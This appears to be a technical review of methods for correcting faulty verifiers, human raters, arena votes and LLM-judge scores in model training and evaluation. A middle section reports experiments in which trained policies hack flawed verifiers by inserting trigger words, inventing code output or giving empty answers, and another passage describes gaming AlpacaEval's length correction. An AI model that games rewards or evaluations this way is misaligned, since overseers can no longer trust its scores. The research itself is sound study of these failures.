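The coding runs by Rad and colleagues, which switched from improvement to decline around J = 0, also show how much each level of verifier error reduces performance. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's results at chosen rates. They did five runs of 1,410 steps per setting, without a KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

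| Youden's J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

These runs were too short to test the prediction that every policy with a positive J eventually catches up with one trained on an accurate verifier.

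In the two rows with J at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The gap in advantage between right and wrong answers, which is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, may explain why. When a model is right 13% of the time, a 70% false positive rate gives a standard deviation of 0.44 and a gap of 0.68. With a 70% false negative rate, the verifier rejects nearly every answer and accepts only right ones, so the standard deviation is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56.

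Rad and colleagues kept both error rates fixed during each run. Their theory allows the rates to change, in which case J gives only the current direction of learning.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied verifiers whose error rates change because the policy learns to cause the errors. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always determine the correct answer. Their two main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. They added one kind of error at a time to an accurate verifier and trained for 500 steps, with four answers to each sum.

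Some of the verifier's errors were random. Others depended on the answer: the verifier rejected right answers in a certain format, accepted wrong answers close enough to the truth, or accepted any answer containing a certain word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
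| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False negatives tied to a format did little lasting damage because the policy learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

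False positives tied to a feature were much worse. An answer with the planted word always received a reward of 1, while an ordinary answer averaged about 0.2 at the start of training. Training therefore made the word more common, along with whatever the model tended to write around it.

With "Certainly", the policy began its answers with the word and then worked through the sum much as before. Accuracy rose at first, but once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them earned a reward of 1. The advantages were then close to zero, so learning stalled.

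With "python", the policy wrote a short program and invented its output, because it could not run code. For the sum above, it reported −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training made the policy do this more often and work through the arithmetic step by step less often, and accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a feature. They calculate each answer's advantage using an accurate verifier, then average it over the answers that contain the feature. A positive value means these answers tend to be better than the others. They trained OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one per run, and describe four in detail.

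| Phrase that earns a reward | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. "Reason step by" led to collapse because the policy learned to repeat the prompt, which contained the phrase, instead of answering. Responses containing "Let me verify" were wrong about as often as those containing "Reason step by", but the phrase was rarer, and it disappeared while the policy learned to do the sums.

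### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

A verifier that accepts every answer containing "reason step by" has a false-positive rate of roughly 13% at the start of training and no false negatives, so its J is about 0.87. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of 0.5. A team that compared the two by J before training would choose the first, but accuracy fell to 2% with that verifier and reached 87% with the second.

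J applies to the policy's current answers, and training changes those answers. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so J fell close to zero.

Narrowing a verifier's error can make the trained policy worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, leaving only those above the true value or only those below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the trained policies did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

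The outcome also depends on the policy, and an error that is disastrous for one model can be harmless for another. When trained with the "python" verifier, the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word and learned about as well as with an accurate verifier.

### Why a correction with fixed rates fails

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and any wrong answer that contains "python". At the start, 1% of the wrong answers contain the word. The backward correction gives an accepted answer a reward of (1 − 0.01)/0.99 = 1 and a rejected one about −0.01, so it changes almost nothing. Later, 95% of the wrong answers contain the word, but the correction still assumes 1%.

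Updating the rate would not solve the problem. With a false-positive rate of 95%, an accepted answer still earns (1 − 0.95)/0.05 = 1, and a rejected one earns −19. A wrong answer with "python" therefore earns as much as a right answer. The correction uses only the verdict, which is the same for both, so separating them requires information about the answer itself.

The appeals step cannot help either, because it rechecks only rejected answers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections leave a bias when errors depend on features of the answer, and they recommend also improving the verifier if surface features predict its verdicts. Their test with format-dependent errors did not cover this case, because its false positives were not tied to a feature the policy could learn to produce.

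*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) also distinguishes an error's rate from its shape, meaning the kinds of answers it affects, and describes a way to find the shape without human labels. A program rewrites a right answer in an equivalent form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". If the verifier rejects the rewrite, the rejection is certainly a false negative. The program can also change the answer's meaning, in which case an acceptance is certainly a false positive. These tests find only the errors that someone has written a rewriting rule for.

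Egashira and colleagues also tried using an accurate verifier for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough that training which would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and so provided no learning signal, which left the policy to learn only from the steps with the accurate verifier.

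Making the error less reliable also helped. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word.

### How far other studies agree

Gupta and Joshi find broad support for distinguishing random errors from errors a policy can learn to trigger. The second kind also occurs in verifiers that nobody has tampered with. In one study, a language-model verifier tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned that the verifier accepted empty answers.

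The evidence on random errors is more mixed. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4, which should in theory only slow learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, but they trained without a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring that limit in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points, so some of the loss attributed to verifier errors may come from the training set-up.

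Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which the forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates. That study replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, so the errors depended on the question. According to the review, nobody has tested either correction on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and some of these models may have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in one popular maths test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. In another study, training the same Qwen model with random rewards raised its accuracy on that test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for accurate rewards. A gain on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a correction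 works. Cai and colleagues' result for Llama is less likely to be affected by this problem, but the gain of 1.4 points is their smallest.

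## How are human ratings and votes corrected?

For most tasks, no program can check an answer, so developers ask people to rate answers or vote between two of them. Some raters are harsher than others, and voters respond to features such as length. An analyst can often estimate these effects from the ratings themselves if different raters' work overlaps.

### Putting two raters on one scale

Suppose rater A gives model X's answers an average score of 5.0 out of 7, and rater B gives model Y's answers an average of 4.6. Both raters also scored the same 40 answers, on which A averaged 5.2 and B averaged 4.4. B is stricter by 0.8, so on A's scale Y's average is 4.6 + 0.8 = 5.4. Y therefore leads by 0.4 after the correction, whereas X led by 0.4 before it.

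Without the shared answers, B's lower average could mean that B is strict or that Y is worse, and more ratings of separate answers would not show which. When both raters score the same answer, its quality is the same for both, so a persistent gap must come from the raters. The overlap can also be indirect. If A and B have each scored some answers in common with a third rater, the analyst can add the gap from A to the third rater and the gap from the third rater to B to get the gap from A to B.

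The correction is itself uncertain. If the gap between A and B varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap over 40 answers has a standard error of 0.16. Y's lead is then 2.5 standard errors from zero, before counting the noise in each model's own average. Linking A and B through a third rater who shares 40 answers with each would raise the standard error to 0.22.

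Overlapping ratings reveal only differences between raters. If A and B are both half a point too generous, the gap between them is still 0.8. To detect leniency shared by all the raters, the analyst needs a reference from outside the group.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding 0.8 to all of B's scores turns a 7 into a 7.8 on a scale that ends at 7. The many-facet Rasch model avoids this problem by describing the odds of each score against the score just below it. In the form used by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, it is

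log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = answer quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

- **Answer quality** is the number the analyst wants. Each answer has one value, whoever rates it.
- **Item difficulty** belongs to a criterion on the rating form, such as coherence or factual accuracy. High scores are harder to get on some criteria than on others.
- **Rater severity** is higher for stricter raters.
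- **Threshold k** describes how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k. The step from 6 to 7 may be harder than the step from 3 to 4.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the item difficulty is 0.3 and the threshold between 2 and 3 is 0.2. For a rater with zero severity, the log-odds of giving a 3 rather than a 2 are 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1, so a rater who gives one of these two scores gives a 3 in 73% of cases. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are zero and the share falls to 50%.

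A program estimates all the terms together by searching for the values that make the recorded ratings most probable. Adding 1 to every rater's severity and every answer's quality changes none of the predictions, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, for instance by setting the average severity to zero. As in the two-rater problem, the analyst cannot tell from the ratings whether the whole group is lenient.

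The same severity has less effect near the ends of the scale. The table shows this for scores from 1 to 4 with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5.

| Answer quality minus item difficulty | Average score, severity 0 | Average score, severity 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 | 2.50 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |

If a team measured the gap on middling answers and added 0.59 to all the strict rater's scores, it would over-correct the scores for excellent answers by almost half a point.

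Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater a separate set of thresholds, which captures centrality, the habit of staying in the middle of the scale. Raters with this habit have widely spaced thresholds, so they give a 7 only to superb answers and a 1 only to terrible ones. Their ratings make good and bad models look more alike than they are.

### How adjustment changed a ranking of summaries

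Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings OpenAI had collected for its research on training summarisers with human feedback. Fifteen raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Agreement between raters was low to moderate, at 0.31 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

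T5, which was trained on human-written news summaries, had the highest raw average of the trained models. Another model trained on such summaries came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Three raters were consistently severe and three consistently lenient, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

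The size of the change is surprising because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A strict rater should lower all 19 scores by similar amounts, so severity should have little effect on the raw ranking. The fitting procedure may explain part of the change. The researchers could not estimate a version of the model that compared all 19 sources at once, so they fitted each source separately. Each fit has its own zero, and comparing the results assumes that these zeros match. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and no outside standard confirms the new order.

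They also fitted a similar model without rater terms. In that version, the best model trained with human feedback had already moved up to second place behind T5, so some of the change did not come from correcting for the raters.

### Why one adjustment per rater can fail

A change of raters can also hide a trend. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings on nine aspects, such as audio quality and delays in the agent's replies. Reviewer A worked on all 14 batches, while Reviewer B joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

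The two reviewers mostly scored different recordings from the same batch, so the comparison assumes that neither got harder recordings. B's average score across the nine aspects was 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Batch, which reflects when the interview took place, explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

The agent's raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but by 0.102 after adjustment for the reviewers. The agent had been improving while a stricter reviewer took on half the work, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month.

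A single adjustment for B would still have been wrong for most of the nine aspects. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on delays but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. If the firm added 0.8 to all of B's scores, the delay scores would still be 0.6 too low and the structure scores would be about 0.7 too high. Engineers who worked on the lowest-scoring aspect first might then fix the wrong thing. B was also more lenient than A about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for A.

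Zhang and Esposito found that the reviewers nearly agreed about events, such as whether the video froze, but disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. The standard Rasch formula gives each rater one severity for all items, but here each reviewer needed a separate severity for each aspect.

Severity also varied over time. In the nine batches that both reviewers scored, the gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, a wider range than chance would explain. A constant adjustment was still accurate enough to show the trend over several months, but not to judge a single batch.

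If A and B had both become more lenient over the summer, the scores would look the same as if the agent had improved. Complaints from candidates are a partial check because they do not depend on the reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which agrees with the adjusted trend. However, the mix of candidates also changed, which could have affected both the scores and the complaints.

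Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater across all batches. They would treat each new version of an automated judge as a new rater.

### Language models as raters

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much difference a new version makes. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and each model scored every essay three times. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 essays in English.

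The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores on average. The most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the spread was 15–33% of the scale, while the two trained people who scored each set differed by about 1%.

A team that chose a judge by its correlation with human scores would not notice these offsets, because adding a constant to all of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. For the Portuguese essays, all twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56.

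The twelve models averaged 88 points below the human scores. If Sunkavalli had compared the models only with each other, he would have found the same 219-point spread but missed their average severity of 88 points. The models' offsets are measured from the human scores, which may have offsets of their own because they came from essay-correction websites that did not identify their raters.

Severity changed with every new version:

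| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that replaced Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 would see its average fall by 133 points even if its students' writing had not changed. The shifts have no common direction, so knowing one does not help predict the next. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting platform, and changes in how the platform ran them may explain part of the shifts.

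Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and the new version would detect four of these five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would require about 100 essays.

Sunkavalli also tested correcting a judge's scores by subtracting its average error on a few essays with human scores. Using ten such essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167, and using a hundred reduced it to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges and the human raters disagreed about particular essays. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Nova Lite before correction. Correction with a hundred essays cut this to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%.

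A constant falls short partly because severity can depend on essay quality. In two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to the human raters. Of the other two sets, one showed no such pattern and one showed the reverse.

Severity did not clearly affect which judge agreed best with people. Sunkavalli had predicted that removing it would reorder the judges, but any changes in the order were small enough to be due to chance. The test could have missed small effects.

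The items can also work differently for language models and people. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted the Rasch model to nine language models' ratings of hateful comments and compared the resulting scale with one based on more than 11,000 human raters. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. But the language models required much stronger evidence than people did to rate a comment as dehumanising its target or calling for violence or genocide. A single severity adjustment per model cannot correct this, for the same reason that a single adjustment failed for reviewer B.

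Adjusting for rater severity, even correctly, does not remove disagreements about individual answers. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 small language models. After adjustment for severity, criterion and thresholds, the two estimates of summary quality correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when only the expert raters and the larger language models were included, so much of the disagreement came from the choice of raters.

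### Correcting votes for style

Votes between two answers have no scale for a rater to be strict on, but features of the answers can still influence them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called style control for Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. The site ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which finds the strengths that best explain who won each vote. Style control adds terms for how the answers look:

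log odds that the left answer wins = strength of left model − strength of right model + sum of (style weight × style difference)

The style features are the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each one, the style difference is

(left value − right value) / (left value + right value)

rescaled so that the weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Between answers of 500 and 520 tokens the result is about 0.02 before rescaling, while between 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33.

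The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together, and the ranking uses only the strengths. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes (log odds of 0.41), and its answers are typically longer by one unit. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.25 for length. Subtracting that leaves 0.16, so the model would win 54% of votes between equally long answers.

The regression can separate a model's strength from its style only if the two don't always vary together across the votes. If one model's answers were always longer than another's by the same proportion, votes between those two could not show whether the first model wins because of length or substance. Votes on other pairs of models supply the missing information because the style weights are the same for all models. Shared answers serve the same purpose in correcting for differences between raters.

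Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length.

The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
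|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus could rank 14th, 8th or 10th depending on which features the analyst controlled for. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a version of the same post on Arena's site, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that choosing which features to control for is partly a matter of interpretation.

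### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The same kind of regression can correct the verdicts of an automated judge. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer to each instruction with a baseline model's answer. The original score was the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit

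log odds of winning = model term + length weight × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the model or the baseline than others. Tanh levels off, so each further increase in the length difference has less effect. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and the value never exceeds 1. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all instructions.

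Suppose a model's term is −0.2, the length weight is 0.6, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, the log odds are −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.26, which gives a win rate of 56%. Removing the length term lowers the log odds to −0.2 and the win rate to 45%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's original win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% under these instructions, while its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. In the corrected ranking, an older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, and several open, preference-trained models that wrote long answers fell eight.

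The corrected ranking also agreed better with the one from Chatbot Arena votes, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94 across 38 models, though the improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking had no style control at the time, so it included any preference the voters had about length. The result suggests that the judge favoured length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the right weight for length is zero.

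AlpacaEval's length correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a high win rate at equal length, so the score rose from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. This works because AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for each model. Penalizing large length weights reduced the score to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

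The corrected win rate still varies with length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length it was told to aim for.

### Current practice

Style adjustments have spread beyond Chatbot Arena to the ranking method in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Arena has also extended its own adjustment to cover the sentiment of an answer, but warns that answers with a positive tone may also have better content.

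Arena also uses the same regression to correct offsets unrelated to style. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into votes between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each offset to the regression in May 2026.

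The preference for the answer on the left is clearly an offset, because an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality. The advantage for models from the same company is less clearly an offset, because such a model might continue the conversation more smoothly, and a user could reasonably value that.

### Is style part of what voters value?

The same doubt applies to length and formatting. Someone who asks for a packing list and votes for a checklist over a dense paragraph has received a more useful answer. A company that wants to know which chatbot people will enjoy using should therefore look at the uncorrected votes. LMSYS also gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The regression may attribute part of that improvement to length and remove it from the model's score.

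But a model can easily write longer answers. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 64% without adding to its knowledge. Someone who needs correct answers to tax questions wants to know which model is most accurate, and can ask for a shorter or longer answer. Dubois and colleagues add that length may predict people's preferences well at first, but less well once developers start optimising for the score.

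In controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the longer answer just 34% of the time, which suggests that padding alone did not appeal to them. Yet longer answers tend to win on Arena. They may contain more useful content, in which case style control over-corrects. Or casual voters may reward length that careful raters would not, in which case style control removes a real offset. The existing votes are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and formatting.

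Stating a length limit in the instruction may also avoid the question of how long an answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes this, arguing that many requests have no well-defined right length. Both models then have to meet the same limit, and an answer that exceeds it has failed to follow the instruction.

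## How are an automated judge's scores corrected against human labels?

A team can have an automated judge mark 10,000 of a model's answers, but it can rarely afford more than a few hundred careful human labels. If the team only wants to report an average, such as the share of answers that are good, it can use the human labels to correct the average directly instead of correcting every verdict. It can do this with the Rogan-Gladen correction, a formula from disease screening, or with prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer method.

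### Inverting the judge's error rates

The share of answers that a judge accepts (the raw rate) depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the share of answers that are good (the true rate). Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If 10% of a town tests positive, the formula gives (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), so about 6% of the town is ill and nearly half of the positive results are false alarms.

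*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to judges. Suppose people label 200 of a model's answers and find 100 good and 100 bad. The judge accepts 90 of the good answers and 30 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. It also accepts 60% of a test set of 10,000 other answers by the same model. The corrected rate of good answers in the test set is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

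The backward correction for verifiers applies the same algebra to individual rewards. Group normalisation cancels this correction during training, but it still affects a reported pass rate.

### Subtracting the average gap

PPI doesn't use the two error rates. It measures the average gap between judge and human on the reference set, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls the rectifier, and subtracts it:

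corrected rate = judge's average on the test set − (judge's average − human average on the reference set)

In the example, the judge accepts 120 of the 200 reference answers (0.60) and people accept 100 (0.50). The gap is 0.10, so the corrected rate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, the same as with Rogan-Gladen.

PPI also works for scores that aren't yes or no, such as marks from 1 to 10. It makes no assumption about how the judge errs, but the reference answers must be a random sample from the same population as the test set.

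### How much weight to give the judge

A small random sample of reference answers can be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the judge accepts 64% of the reference answers and 60% of the test set, and people accept 52.5% of the reference answers. The reference answers are probably a little better than the test set as a whole, so the human acceptance rate is probably too high. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) lowers it by the full 4-point difference, to 48.5%.

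That is too much, because the judge is sometimes wrong. At the example's error rates, 75% of the answers it accepts are good, and so are 12.5% of those it rejects. Replacing a rejected answer with an accepted one therefore adds only 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 good answers on average. Four extra percentage points of accepted answers suggest 4 × 0.625 = 2.5 extra points of good ones, so the best estimate is 50%.

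Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, build this adjustment into the method with a weight λ:

corrected rate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the test set − judge's average on the reference set)

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If n is the number of reference answers and N the size of the test set, the weight that gives the least noisy estimate is

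λ = covariance of judge and human scores / ((1 + n/N) × variance of judge scores)

In the example, the covariance is 0.45 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.15 and the variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. When the test set is much larger than the reference set, λ is therefore about 0.15 / 0.24 = 0.625, as before. In practice, a program estimates λ from the data.

The weight changes how noisy the estimate is, but any fixed weight gives the right answer on average if the reference set is a random sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores with a standard deviation of 1, adding noise of 0.1, 1 or 2 to imitate judges of different quality. The best weights for these judges are about 0.99, 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted estimate was essentially never worse than plain PPI or human labels alone, and it was clearly better than both for the judge with noise of 1.

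### Reusing the labels for another model

Suppose the team tests a stronger model that gives good answers 80% of the time. The judge accepts 78% of its answers, as in the earlier example of a strong model. To save money, the team reuses the human labels it collected for the first model's answers.

| | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Raw rate | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
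| Old offset of 0.10 subtracted | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Subtracting the old offset moves the second model's score from 2 points too low to 12 points too low. It lowers both models' scores equally, so the gap between them stays at 18 points. PPI++ with the old labels and a weight of 0.625 gives an even worse estimate, 0.61, because it pulls the estimate towards the first model's human average. If people labelled a sample of the second model's answers, PPI would give 0.80, because the judge scores those answers 0.02 too low on average.

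Rogan-Gladen correctly estimates the second model's rate of good answers without new labels only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers. That condition can easily fail. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers of any length, 50% of long bad answers and 10% of short bad ones. Half of the first model's bad answers are long, which gives the specificity of 0.7 that the team measured. If 90% of the second model's answers are long, and 80% are good at either length, the judge accepts 81.2% of them. Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates gives 85.3%, which is further from the true 80% than the raw rate.

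Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group and then combining the results. In this example, that would give exactly 80%. The method works only for features the team has thought to group by, and each group needs its own reference labels.

### Why judges overrate weak models and underrate strong ones

A weak model gives the judge many bad answers to accept wrongly, while a strong one gives it many good answers to reject wrongly. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of mistake cancel when the true rate equals

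(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For the example judge, this is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. When 75% of answers are good, the judge wrongly accepts 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 7.5%, so the errors cancel and the raw rate is correct. The judge overrates every model whose true rate is below 75% and underrates every model whose true rate is above it.

### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

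Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena for six older models, including GPT-4, Claude-v1 and LLaMA-13B. They estimated each model's win rate, meaning how often voters preferred its answer to a randomly chosen opponent's. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. The researchers used 10% of the pairs as the reference set and the rest as the test set, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

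The judge's raw win rates were wrong on average for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero for each. The experiment treats the votes as the truth, so the corrected rates include any preference voters have for length or formatting. The random splits made the reference pairs resemble the test pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether error rates measured on one model apply to another.

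With other judges, they also checked how often the estimated win rates put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of pairs used as reference | Right order, raw | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranked the models incorrectly in every split before correction. GPT-4.1's scores usually ranked them correctly, but correcting those scores with a small reference set made the ranking less reliable because the estimated error rates were noisy. Two of the models, Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5-3B, had true win rates of 35.8% and 30.0%, so a small error could reverse their order.

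Human labels alone can also give a better estimate than corrected judge scores. In a comparison using votes on Alpaca-13B, none of seven judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than a simple average of the same number of human labels.

### When the reference set has a different share of good answers

Teams often collect their reference labels once and keep using them while the models change. Lee and colleagues used the example judge to simulate this, keeping the share of good answers at 50% in the test set and varying it from 25% to 75% in the reference set. The table shows the average result each formula implies. The correct result is always 0.50.

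| Good answers in the reference set | Human labels alone | PPI | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

PPI goes wrong because the average gap between judge and human depends on the share of good answers. The gap is 0.20 when a quarter of the reference answers are good and zero when three-quarters are. Another common method calculates the share of good answers among the reference answers the judge accepted and among those it rejected, then applies those two shares to the test set. It gives 0.32 in the first row and 0.66 in the last.

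The Rogan-Gladen correction uses only the judge's error rates on good and bad answers, so the mix of good and bad answers doesn't matter. However, the simulation held both error rates fixed, as the formula assumes, so it provides no evidence that real judges satisfy that assumption.

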